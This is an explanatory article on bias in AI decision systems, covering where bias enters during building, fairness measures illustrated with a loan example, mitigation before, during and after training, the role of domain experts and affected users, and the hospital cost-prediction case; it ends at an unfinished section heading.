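# Domain experts in finding, correcting and auditing bias in AI systems

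## Bias in AI systems and the part people play in addressing it

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a systematic and unfair difference in how the system treats people or groups. Hospitals, banks, employers and courts use AI to score, rank and sort people. A biased system can turn down creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from another, or miss heart attacks more often in women than in men. Statistical tests reveal many such differences, but they reveal much less when the records are distorted or when staff use a score for a purpose its makers didn't intend. It usually takes someone who knows the field to notice these problems.

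Domain experts are people with working knowledge of the field where a system operates, such as doctors, social workers, recruiters and lenders' lawyers. They don't need to know machine learning. Affected users are the people a system judges or serves, and they know it through its effects on them. Both groups help to find bias, correct it and audit systems. An audit is a documented examination against stated criteria that ends in findings someone can act on. Both groups also have biases, which can enter a system through the same ratings and decisions through which they contribute their knowledge.

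### Bias and random error

Statisticians use "bias" for any systematic gap between an estimate and the true value, without any moral judgment. In machine learning, the word can also mean whatever leads a program to prefer one generalization over another when both fit the data. No program could learn without some bias of this kind, so some researchers call bias an intrinsic part of AI, according to *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research* (2026). *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Systems* (Orphanou, Otterbacher and colleagues, 2022) traces the moral sense of the word to Friedman and Nissenbaum, who in 1996 defined biased computer systems as those that "systematically and unfairly discriminate" against individuals or groups. They wanted systems to be judged on freedom from bias as well as on reliability, accuracy and efficiency.

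*A Systematic Review on Human Roles, Solutions, and Methodological Approaches* (Hashky and Ragan, 2026) defines bias as consistent distortions that put particular people or groups at a disadvantage, as opposed to random errors. If a clerk mistypes incomes at random on loan applications, the mistakes hurt some applicants and help others in every group, and over thousands of applications they roughly cancel out. But if the form has no box for income from informal work, it lowers the recorded income of everyone who lives by such work, and collecting more forms does not correct the error.

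"Unfairly" is harder to define, because some differences have legitimate grounds. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (Mehrabi, Morstatter and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a census dataset in which men earn more than women on average and also work more hours per week. It treats the part of the gap that hours account for as "explainable", and so acceptable. A labour market researcher might reply that the difference in hours has causes of its own, and nobody can settle that argument from the numbers.

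Systematic differences are hard to distinguish from random ones when groups are small. In a group of ten applicants, one changed decision moves the approval rate by ten percentage points. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) shows that this problem arises constantly when auditors combine race, gender and age. The usual measures flag gaps in small subgroups that are essentially noise, while fixed thresholds miss real gaps in large groups. Ferrara proposes replacing the single number with a statistical test suited to the size of the group, and accepting that below some size the data cannot show whether there is a violation.

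### Where bias enters, in the order of building

To build a predictive system, people collect past records and choose the model's inputs and the outcome it will predict (the target). They then train the model, which means adjusting it until its predictions fit the records, test it, and put it to use. Researchers have published several catalogues of what can go wrong. Mehrabi and colleagues list 23 types of bias and place them on a loop from data to algorithm to user and back. Orphanou and colleagues, drawing on more than 245 articles, sort problems by the part of the system they affect: the input, the training data, the model, the output, the user, or constraints that outsiders impose.

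For anyone who has to repair a system, the most practical way to classify bias is by the stage at which it arises. Suresh and Guttag (2021), in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, distinguish seven sources this way. They object to the common phrase "the data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object and leaves out the series of human choices that produced it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) still starts from these seven sources and extends the list to nine.

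The first source of bias is past discrimination, which can do harm even when every record is accurate. Suresh and Guttag's example is the word embedding, a list of numbers that represents a word's meaning in language software. Programs compute these numbers from large bodies of text, and the numbers for "nurse" end up close to those for words about women, while those for "engineer" end up close to those for words about men. An embedding computed from one decade's writing reproduces the stereotypes of that decade. Mehrabi and colleagues raise the separate question of whether software should reproduce such a pattern. They discuss a 2018 image search for women chief executives, in which the results leaned towards men at a time when women led only 5% of the Fortune 500 companies.

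Bias can also enter through the choice of target, the variable a model is trained to predict. Courts want to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but their files record arrests rather than crimes. Arrest is therefore used as a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. It is a poor proxy because police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily and so make more arrests there for the same conduct. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that judges in the United States have used, drew on proxies of this kind. Suresh and Guttag report that it wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk significantly more often than white defendants. Routine accuracy checks miss the problem because, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out, they test how well a model predicts the proxy, not whether the proxy measures what matters.

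Measurement can go wrong even with a sensible target. Suppose a company judges factory workers by their number of errors, and inspectors visit one site far more often than the others. They will find more errors there, and the higher count may seem to justify still more inspections, which find more errors again. Measurements can also vary in accuracy. In medicine, a diagnosis stands in for having a condition, but doctors miss some conditions more often in some groups than in others. Suresh and Guttag mention differences by sex and race in diagnoses that depend on assessing pain.

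When people speak of biased data, they usually mean bias from sampling. In one of Suresh and Guttag's scenarios, a medical researcher trains a model on a hospital's past patients to detect heart attacks. She finds that it misses them more often in women and suspects that the records contain too few women who had one. The model improves after she adds more of these records and retrains it. A sample can also represent the population accurately and still include too few people from a particular group. If pregnant patients make up 5% of the adults a model serves, they will also make up 5% of a perfectly representative sample, and the model will have little data about them to learn from.

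The researcher's colleague, in the same scenario, wants to predict which applicants will make good laboratory technicians. His labels, the answers from which the model learns, are ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. The model marks women down. He too collects many more examples of women, and nothing changes, because the new examples carry ratings from the same source. The two cases look identical in a table of results, and the cure for one is useless for the other. (Suresh and Guttag file target, measurement and labelling under one heading, "measurement bias", since each replaces the thing of interest with something recordable. It helps to keep them apart in practice, because different people are in a position to put each one right.)

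The design of a model can also introduce bias. Developers often fit one model to everybody, assuming that an input means the same thing for every group. But levels of HbA1c, a blood measure used to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differ in complicated ways across ethnic groups and between the sexes, so a single model may serve some patients badly even if all groups appear in equal numbers in the data. The meaning of social media posts can also vary between groups. Researchers who studied tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago hired domain experts from the community to interpret them, and learned that some phrases a general tool might classify as threats were lyrics by a local rapper. When engineers shrink a model to make it cheaper to run, it tends to keep the most frequent patterns and lose the most accuracy for people with unusual features.

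A flawed test can miss all of this. Dark-skinned women made up 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two common face-analysis benchmarks, the standard datasets developers use to compare systems. On the second, a system could fail on every dark-skinned woman and still score above 95%.

Deployment, the last stage, can introduce bias into a system that worked well in the laboratory. Suresh and Guttag describe courts that used scores designed to predict reoffending to help decide the length of a sentence, a purpose the scores were not designed for. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes ration shops in India that check identity by fingerprint. Engineers designed the technology under controlled conditions, but the shops used it on labourers whose fingerprints had been worn down by their work. Mehrabi and colleagues stress that a deployed model's decisions shape the data people later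 collect, so bias from one stage can re-enter at another.

Systems that generate text or images have the same stages but often cause a different kind of harm. *The Gold in Bias* (2026), a survey of both older and generative systems, associates decision systems with allocative harm, which is the loss of an opportunity or resource such as a loan. It associates content generators with representational harm, such as a demeaning stereotype.

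### Measuring a difference between groups

Most statistical work on bias relies on a few simple ratios, which a loan example can illustrate. A bank's model decides on 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. The groups might differ in a trait such as race, sex, religion, age or marital status, on which United States credit law forbids discrimination. People who share such a trait form a protected group. In group A, 50 applicants would repay, and the model approves 40 of them and 10 of the other 50. In group B, 20 would repay, and the model approves 16 of them and 16 of the other 80.

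| Measure | Definition in this example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all applicants whom the model approves | 50/100 = 50% | 32/100 = 32% |
| True positive rate | Share of those who would repay whom the model approves | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/20 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | Share of those who would not repay whom the model approves | 10/50 = 0.2 | 16/80 = 0.2 |
| Precision | Share of approved applicants who would repay | 40/50 = 0.8 | 16/32 = 0.5 |

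Each row corresponds to a standard of fairness. Demographic parity requires equal selection rates, and this model fails it because the impact ratio, group B's rate divided by group A's, is only 0.64. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and equalized odds requires equal false positive rates as well. The model meets both. It fails predictive parity, which requires equal precision. Creditworthy applicants in either group have an 80% chance of getting a loan, but half of the bank's borrowers in group B will default, compared with a fifth in group A.

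The model has made no slip that would account for this. The cause is the base rate, the share *p* of each group that would repay, which is 0.5 in group A and 0.2 in group B. Precision depends on it directly:

precision = (true positive rate × *p*) / (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

For group A that gives 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.8, and for group B 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.16) = 0.5. When base rates differ, an imperfect model generally cannot satisfy all the standards at once, so someone has to choose among them.

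The four ratios also cannot detect errors in the repayment records, because three of them assume the records are correct and the selection rate ignores repayment. Suppose the bank's files count any late payment as a default, and that 20 of the 80 supposed defaulters in group B would pay in full, a little late. Suppose too that the model approves 4 of these 20, the same rate as for other supposed defaulters. Group B then has 40 good borrowers and the model approves 20 of them, for a true positive rate of 0.5. If group A's records are sound, its rate is still 0.8, but the bank's own report would show 0.8 for both groups. A loan officer who knows how the files record late payers could see the problem, but no calculation on the files alone would show it.

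### Before, during and after training

Mitigation is any change to a system's data, training, outputs or use that is meant to reduce bias. Technical methods fall into three classes by when they act, and Mehrabi and colleagues write that the choice among them depends on what the developer is allowed to change.

Before training, developers can alter the data. They may add records from a group that has too few, drop some from a group that has many, or give certain records more weight so that errors on them count more during training. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also describes methods that recode the inputs to obscure a sensitive trait while keeping the information useful for prediction. These methods do not require changes to the learning procedure, and the same altered data can be used to train many models. However, they do not address bias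 that arises during training.

Developers can reduce bias during training by changing the model's objective, which is ordinarily to minimize prediction error. They can add a penalty that grows with the gap between groups in, for example, true positive rates, so that training balances prediction error against that gap. In adversarial training, developers train a second model to predict each person's group from the first model's output, and train the first model to make those predictions fail. These methods require access to the inside of the model, which a hospital or bank that bought its system from a vendor may not have. They also take more computing and can lower overall accuracy.

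After training, developers can adjust a model's outputs without changing the model, for instance by setting a different cut-off score for each group. This is the only technical option when the model is a sealed product, but it can be crude. If the bank in the example lowered the cut-off score for group B until the selection rates matched, it would approve 18 more people in that group. At most 4 of them would repay, because the bank had refused only 4 good applicants there. Precision in group B would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 at best. Hashky and Ragan caution that such methods may leave the root cause of a bias in place.

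Suresh and Guttag add that a fix works only if it addresses the stage where the bias arose. More data can fix a sample that is too small, but a bad proxy or prejudiced ratings require a different way of measuring or labelling, because new records would pass through the same faulty measurement. A model that wrongly treats different groups alike must be able to treat them differently, so making its predictions independent of group membership will probably not help. Misuse at deployment may require showing more clearly what a score means and how uncertain it is. Suresh and Guttag chose not to include a checklist of fixes because it might suggest that a general solution exists, and they acknowledge that the right response is sometimes not to deploy a system.

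### Domain experts in the research on mitigation

Choosing the right fix for a bias requires knowing its source, and much of that knowledge lies outside computer science. Recognizing signs of past discrimination takes some knowledge of the field's history, and knowing which groups of patients need separate treatment takes medical knowledge. Suresh and Guttag recommend working with both domain specialists and affected people to choose the groups and measures used in testing, because their interests can differ. In predictive policing, for example, the police may care most about not missing dangerous people, while residents care about not being suspected without cause.

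Published research on mitigation gives experts a small part. Hashky and Ragan reviewed 100 papers from 2018 to 2024, all of which proposed some way to reduce bias, and worked out who would have to do what for each proposal to succeed. AI practitioners, such as data scientists and engineers, had a role in 97% of them. Policymakers had one in 16%, the annotators who label data in 9%, domain experts in 5% and end users in 4%. A paper can count under several headings. (The figure for experts is rough as well as low: the review counts five papers but cites six.)

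Few proposals involve experts, and they do so in different ways. In one, activists who document killings of women helped design both the datasets and the models. Another had clinicians and others review an ethical framework for clinical tools, and a third sets out a procedure for labelling medical images with specialists from several branches of medicine. Hashky and Ragan conclude that experts contribute most in framing the problem, collecting the data, evaluating the model and monitoring it after deployment. Most of the research focuses instead on algorithms, with 72 of the 100 papers offering an algorithm or algorithmic framework. Of these, 48 act during training, 19 before it and 11 after it, with a few papers in more than one class.

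The 5% figure covers only research on reducing bias, because Hashky and Ragan left out papers that detect or audit bias without offering a way to reduce it. It therefore doesn't measure how often experts take part in finding bias. The sample comes from seven computing conferences, and a search of medical or legal journals might have turned up more doctors and lawyers. Many papers never stated who should do the work, so the reviewers had to infer the roles from context. A method whose description never mentions a domain expert was probably not designed with one in mind. Only two of the 100 papers tested their proposal in the setting where people would use it.

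## Choosing the experts and giving them a say

A hospital that suspects bias in its heart-attack model could consult a cardiologist, a discrimination lawyer, a triage nurse or a patient whose heart attack the staff missed. Each knows things the others don't. Few projects can consult everybody, so the choice of people largely determines which biases anyone will notice.

### Four kinds of knowledge

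A cardiologist can use her professional knowledge to judge whether the model's inputs cover the symptoms women report as well as those men report, and whether a difference between groups has a medical explanation. A lawyer knows which differences the law forbids and, in lending, may also vet the inputs. Legal knowledge also matters because the law can restrict what a team may measure. For example, makers of software for American schools usually can't collect each pupil's race or sex, because school policies and privacy law forbid it.

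A nurse has frontline knowledge from handling cases every day. She knows which questions staff skip when the ward is busy and whose records end up with blanks. Any teacher would likewise know which pupils at the school use a piece of software. In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) report that a developer of tutoring software told them a school's demographic figures can mislead, because sometimes only the gifted or the remedial pupils use the product.

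A patient who gave up waiting and went home knows what happened to her afterwards, but the hospital's files may show only that she left. Affected users may also have different priorities from the people who build systems. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which AI practitioners were more likely to put fairness ahead of performance, while the general public leaned towards safety and privacy.

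Researchers rarely compare kinds of expert directly. One exception is the Chicago project on gang-related tweets, where community members and graduate students of social work did the same labelling task. Díaz and Smith (2024), in *What Makes An Expert?*, report that the community members recognised details of gang interactions that the students missed. Community members had coached the students for the task, but the coaching evidently didn't pass on everything the community knew. It is unclear how much the difference affected the resulting model.

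A project may need different people at different stages. Díaz and Smith suggest that linguists could advise on the features of a language, for instance, while community groups judge how people understand it.

### Whom researchers call an expert

Díaz and Smith searched a large bibliography of computer science for papers with phrases such as "domain expert" or "expert knowledge" in the title. They kept 112 that described building a machine learning system or part of one. In 51 of these, the researchers gave no explicit criteria for calling anyone an expert or a non-expert. Díaz and Smith could often infer a criterion from the study's design. In one paper, for example, the "experts in biology" were three graduate students and an undergraduate. For 29 papers they found no obvious definition. All 112 papers had expertise in the title, so papers that mention experts only in passing are unlikely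 to define it more often.

Where researchers did state their criteria, they mostly relied on degrees, certificates and job titles. They rarely looked for knowledge gained in other ways. Díaz and Smith also counted what the experts did, and one paper can count several times:

| What the experts did | Instances |
|---|---|
| Supplied data for training or testing, mostly as labels | 52 |
| Explained or checked established facts and processes | 32 |
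| Used the system or tried it out | 29 |
| Advised on the problem and its context | 18 |
| Helped decide what the system should do or how it should work | 4 |

Experts helped formulate the problem, which includes deciding what the system should predict, in only four instances. Just 18 papers involved experts in more than one phase of development.

Labelling is experts' main role partly because their time is expensive, data scientists need a while to learn a new field, and a learning algorithm can use a column of labels but not a doctor's explanation of why the question is badly framed. Díaz and Smith also attribute this to the mistaken assumption that researchers can extract knowledge from an expert and use it anywhere. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe observed the same belief in 1993 among builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists. Some researchers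 do look for knowledge that isn't in textbooks. One team asked clinicians to judge simulated sepsis cases from experience instead of following guidelines. But even this knowledge usually enters a system as data, and experts who only supply labels have little chance to object that the categories are wrong.

The review is a limited guide to fairness work because it covers machine learning in general, and its search missed papers that discuss experts without using the chosen phrases in their titles. Its main finding still fits newer systems, for which companies want more highly qualified people than before, but still mainly for data. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes specialists with graduate degrees in subjects from physics to comparative literature who now work as AI "tutors", correcting chatbots' answers.

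For *The Deskilling of Domain Expertise in AI Development*, Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan (2022) interviewed 68 developers building AI for places with few resources, where farmers, radiologists and other experts help gather data. The developers gave these experts repetitive, standardized tasks. When the data turned out poor, they blamed the experts for being corrupt, lazy or non-compliant, and tried to discipline them. Sambasivan and Veeraraghavan call this deskilling and argue that developers should create datasets and models together with the experts.

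The interviews record developers' opinions, so they can't show how often the complaints were justified. Some field workers surely cut corners. But suppose a farmer leaves a box blank because the form has no option for his crop. If the developers penalize blanks, they will get a wrong answer instead and lose the only sign that the form was faulty.

The same pattern appears outside AI. McLellan and Eyre, in *Rethinking rigor, knowledge hierarchies, and deskilled data collectors*, argue that agricultural researchers harm their own data when they treat field officers as unskilled labor for surveys that distant scientists designed. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) makes a related point about crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. They are in the best position to explain how they compiled a dataset, but the people who commission the work more commonly treat them as a possible source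 of bias, which they can also be.

### When companies bring experts in

In 2019 few companies had a routine for choosing domain experts and involving them. Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners from 25 product teams at 10 companies, then surveyed 267 more. Many worried about their own blind spots. One technical director said that teams think first of ethnicity and gender, but that the groups worth checking depend on the field. For software that marks essays, it may matter more whether the writer is a native speaker. One team knew that its image captioning misidentified celebrities from some countries, but couldn't easily add the right photographs because nobody on the team knew what those celebrities looked like.

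In Holstein and colleagues' survey, 51% of respondents said it was very or extremely accurate that their teams often discovered serious problems only after release, despite running user studies. Only 21% said their team gave fairness at least a lot of priority. The researchers had recruited some interviewees from teams whose products the press had criticized, and thought their sample might be unusually motivated. If so, ordinary teams may have done worse. Among other remedies, Holstein and colleagues suggested recruiting outside "experts" from varied backgrounds for particular tasks.

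The right people can be in a meeting and still not understand each other. Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, studied 23 practitioners, including two subject matter experts, at 17 companies. Much of the work they describe is explaining technical concepts to colleagues in other roles. One data scientist and several user researchers wrote a glossary that explained measures such as equalized odds using situations from their healthcare service. A product manager held regular meetings where the whole team discussed what the model's false positives and false negatives meant in use.

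Other practitioners had to work around their own organizations. At one company, a data scientist's checklist for racial bias was repeatedly rejected. The team finally got its questions out by adding them to the privacy form that everyone already had to complete before a launch. Some product managers turned fairness into scores because engineers respond to numbers, but one of them admitted that this loses "a lot of nuances of fairness". Scoring also puts experts at a disadvantage, because nurses and patients often share what they know by describing what happened. One subject matter expert complained of teams that discuss fairness at the start of each season "almost like an empty gesture" and then drop it.

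The 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 studies of industry practice published between 2019 and August 2025 and shows some progress. Before 2022 there was little evidence that companies involved users in this work. Since then, researchers have documented users testing products for harmful behaviour, and clinicians and medical ethicists evaluating healthcare systems. Teams still tend to involve users only after settling the core features, and developers often hear users' views second-hand from user researchers.

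Good experts are expensive and busy. In two of the studies, companies tried to involve them in evaluating models but couldn't because of budgets and schedules. Every healthcare study in the review reported that privacy rules made it hard to share data with clinicians. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give this kind of work lower priority than other AI development. Experts may also question the project itself, which a manager with a launch date may not welcome. In one study, healthcare experts worried that the pressure to reach the market quickly conflicted with patient care.

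Academic researchers face similar pressures. *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Fahimi, Russo and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with ten senior computer scientists in Europe who work on fairness. The scientists were interested in working with other fields, but writing proposals, securing funds and producing papers left them little room to go beyond what their own discipline expects. This may help explain why Hashky and Ragan found a role for domain experts in so few proposals for reducing bias.

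Most of this evidence comes from interviews, and only two of the 161 studies used controlled experiments. The studies provide good evidence of the obstacles practitioners perceive, but much weaker evidence of how much bias a company would prevent by involving experts earlier.

### The choices a team has to make

A team can decide which expertise it needs by following one case from the first form to its final consequences and listing everyone who deals with it. Díaz and Smith recommend also asking who has relevant knowledge without the usual credentials. If the first complaints after release come from a group the team hadn't thought to list, it probably asked the wrong people.

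There is no standard number of experts. A user researcher told Holstein and colleagues that their team tested its chatbot with eight or ten people at a time. If a group makes up 5% of users, a random panel of ten has about a 60% chance of including nobody from it (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). The team would need 59 randomly chosen people to bring that chance below 5%, but far fewer if it recruited from the group on purpose. It also helps to have at least two people from each field, because with only one cardiologist the team can't tell her personal habits from the practice of cardiology. A panel is too small if one member often has to speak for a whole community.

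The team should vet experts for the knowledge or experience the question requires. Díaz and Smith describe studies that asked for board-certified dermatologists, or for engineers with more than ten years of experience in maintaining machines. An affected user needs experience of the system's effects, which no certificate can prove. The team should also check the experts for bias. An engineer in Holstein and colleagues' study proposed testing essay markers by slipping in essays rewritten in another group's style, with the content unchanged, to see whether the marks changed. Signs of poor vetting include documents that mention "experts" without naming their field, and specialists who give confident answers about fields they don't know.

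Experts can only comment on what the team shows them. They need to know what the system is for, what it predicts, which inputs it uses and what happens to a person who gets a high or low score. They should also see real mistakes, with identifying details removed if privacy rules require it. Díaz and Smith cite a project on doctors' clinical notes in which the developers explained the system's goals and parts to the physicians, then worked out the labels with them over several rounds. If the experts comment only on wording and layout, the team has probably shown them only the interface.

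Experts will disagree, and the usual practice of keeping only the majority's answer can discard the knowledge the team was looking for. Suppose three social work students label a post as a threat, and two community members recognise it as a song lyric. A majority vote would record it as a threat. The team should keep each person's answer, the reason for it and the kind of expertise behind it. A file with one agreed label per case and no record of disagreement is a warning sign, especially if the cases were hard.

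Before the work starts, the team should decide whether experts can change or stop the system. Experts might have a vote on the target, the right to demand another test, or the power to delay a launch. Without any such right, they depend on the goodwill of a team that has deadlines to meet. A simple way to check whether experts had any influence is to ask the team to name one decision it changed because of them. If nobody can, the experts probably had no influence, because they are unlikely to have found nothing wrong in a sizable system.

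Then there is pay, which the papers in Díaz and Smith's review rarely mention. In August 2026 a researcher told Democracy Now!, an American news programme, that data workers are "really poorly paid". The researcher's team has interviewed more than 4,000 of them and worked in over 30 countries. Low pay also affects who can take part. A consultant may be able to give up an afternoon for nothing, but a cleaner whose loan application the bank refused may not. If the panel gradually loses its affected users and keeps its professionals, pay is one of the first things to check. Paying for time is safer than paying per label, which rewards people for not stopping to question the task. (Money from the company can also make people reluctant to criticize it, a familiar problem with auditors.)

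### Consultation without power

A company can consult doctors and patients, ignore everything they say, and still tell regulators and the public that they took part. That makes the system harder to challenge, so the people it affects may be worse off than if the company had consulted no one.

There are good reasons for this worry. Díaz and Smith cite earlier work on participation in AI, which found that researchers typically set the terms, hold a single session and aim to improve the model's performance. Even when a team hires specialists to speak for a community, the specialists can end up replacing it. Practitioners in several of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed in 2026 feared that their own procedures were becoming box-ticking. Something similar happened in employment law after the United States banned discrimination at work. Companies set up personnel procedures that courts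 accepted as evidence of good faith, even where the companies' practices stayed the same. Legal scholars later found the same pattern in privacy.

Supporters of consultation reply that the law can require more than a meeting. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators make organizations justify their trade-offs, document their reasons and show how they acted on the risks they identified. They also want companies to give named people responsibility and the authority to decide. Applied to expert advice, such a rule could require managers to answer every serious objection in writing before launch and send any they reject to someone outside the product team. If a nurse warned that the model relied on a field her colleagues often left blank, an investigator could later find out who overruled her and why.

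The objection is convincing against panels that can only advise. It is weaker where experts can delay a launch and outsiders can read what the company rejected. But written answers can also become a formality, and so can the bodies that receive them. A few companies have set up algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that approve research on human subjects, but these boards often lack clear authority. Giving experts unlimited power is also unsafe, because a doctor who tends to discount women's pain could block a correction as easily as they could block a bad model. Letting experts pause a launch and demand an answer carries less of that risk than giving them the final say.

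## Checking what the system is trained to predict

Experts should start by checking the target, because accuracy checks and most other later tests don't show whether it is the right one. Yet Díaz and Smith found that teams seldom ask experts about the choice of target.

### How an accurate model can be biased

A hospital that wants to give extra care to its sickest patients has no direct measure of need in its records. Suppose it trains a model to predict next year's spending on each patient instead. The hospital spends $1,000 per illness on patients in group A but only $800 on patients in group B, who live farther away and come in less often. A model that predicts spending perfectly gives the same score, $4,000, to a group A patient with four illnesses and a group B patient with five. If the hospital offers extra care to everyone who scores above $4,500, group A patients qualify with five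 illnesses, but group B patients must have six.

If the hospital spent $800 per illness on everybody, spending would still understate group A's need by as much, but the ranking would be fair. The bias arises because spending understates need more for one group than for the other. A better algorithm would only predict actual spending more accurately.

### Construct validity

Psychologists and political scientists have long dealt with this problem because they study things nobody can observe directly, such as intelligence and ideology, which they call constructs. Construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures the construct it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought the idea into research on AI bias in *Measurement and Fairness*. They argue that many of the harms studied in that research come from confusing a construct, such as a defendant's risk of committing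 another crime, with what a system records, such as arrests.

They separate validity from reliability, which means getting similar numbers when nothing has changed. Many American school districts score teachers by changes in their pupils' test results. One respected New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, so the scores were clearly unreliable. But steady scores can be wrong too, and Jacobs and Wallach list seven ways to look for that:

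| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the numbers look plausible? | A good teacher's score should not jump from 6 to 96 |
| Content | Do they cover everything relevant and nothing else? | Income leaves out wealth, so a rich artist who earns little looks poor |
| Convergent | Do they agree with other sound measures of the same thing? | One teacher scored low despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents |
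| Discriminant | Do they pick up something they shouldn't? | A measure of social position that matched people's sex perfectly would be suspect |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts that played no part in the calculation? | Height should help to predict weight |
| Hypothesis | Do they support what researchers expect of the construct? | People of lower social position should tend to have worse health |
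| Consequential | What happens when people act on them? | A British benefits system could count two monthly wages as one and pay claimants too little |

Validity is a matter of degree, so a target can't simply pass or fail. Agreement between two measures also doesn't prove much if both have the same flaw. For example, Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably match those of any other tool that relies on arrests. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to newer systems, language models that grade other models' output.

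### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

The best-known case of a biased target comes from American hospitals. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model used to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals try to pick the patients who will benefit most, and they assume these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

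The model predicted each patient's total medical costs for the coming year, using age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs from the previous year's insurance claims. It did not use race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% of scores automatically qualified for consideration, and those above the 55th percentile went to their own doctor, who decided whether the programme would help them.

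Obermeyer and colleagues had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. They first checked the model against the target it was trained to predict, which was costs. Black and white patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. At the median score, the averages were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients.

The researchers then compared patients with equal scores by counting their active chronic conditions, a standard summary of health in medical research. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Because this count does not measure severity, the researchers also looked at laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, as well as higher cholesterol, than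 white patients.

Both results were possible because hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. They had fewer operations and specialist visits, and more of their costs came from emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, but insured people can still struggle to reach a clinic, get time off work or find childcare. Obermeyer and colleagues also cite research on mistrust of the health system and on doctors who underestimate Black patients' pain. They couldn't tell from their data how much each cause contributed.

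To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

People often misread the second figure as the result of retraining the model on a better target. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, make this mistake, though they describe the fault itself well, as "competently predicting the wrong thing". Obermeyer and colleagues did retrain models, in a separate experiment. They trained three in the same way on different targets and looked at the top 3% of scores from each:

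| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the share of Black patients, and the model still identified many of the patients with high costs. The increase was much smaller than in the simulation, probably in part because the simulation used the illnesses patients turned out to have, while a real model has to predict them. Even 26.7% may be too low. A chronic condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, so a count of conditions could also understate the needs of people who see doctors less often.

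### What the discovery required

According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), the researchers came across the bias while studying what care programmes achieve, when routine checks showed that Black patients had lower scores than equally sick white patients. They had the model's inputs, its scores and the patients' medical records, a combination that outsiders can rarely get.

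The researchers found the gap with statistics, but they needed medical knowledge to choose the comparison and explain the result. Obermeyer is a practising emergency physician. The team had to know which laboratory values show that a disease is out of control, and why a sick person with insurance might cost little. They also knew that care programmes mainly prevent emergencies and can increase spending on primary care and help at home, which made avoidable costs a sensible target to try.

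The industry had tested its models without asking this question. The Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, on how accurately they predicted cost. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests that each profession may have lacked a different part of the knowledge needed to find the fault. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly unequal access affects spending, compliance staff may not have known how to test for it, and doctors may not have known that a low score could reflect too little past treatment. This is a guess about the people involved, but it is consistent with a fault that no department could have seen alone.

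### What the developer did next

The developer, Optum, repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients across the country and got the same result. At equal scores, its Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than its white patients. The researchers and the company then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or training method. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84%.

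In public, Optum was more defensive. It told Nature that the study's conclusion was "misleading" because hospitals should use the cost model alongside other information, above all "the doctor's expertise". Omar writes in *Unabashed Bias* that the manufacturer also defended the algorithm's accuracy for its original purpose and called on hospitals to make sure underserved patients got effective care. The NYCLU, a civil liberties group, reports that New York State officials asked UnitedHealth Group, which sells the algorithm, to demonstrate that it did not discriminate.

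Optum was right that doctors had a say, but they corrected little of the bias at this hospital. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who actually enrolled. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illnesses within the same bands would have given 26.9%. (The simulations leave out some practical influences on enrolment, such as which clinic a patient attends.)

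The 84% figure comes from an experiment and doesn't show that hospitals switched to the new target. In *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, his written testimony to the US Senate's finance committee, Obermeyer (2024) stated that many of the biased algorithms were still in use. He proposed barring developers from selling a model that predicts costs as one that predicts "health needs".

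### Knee pain and the radiologist's grade

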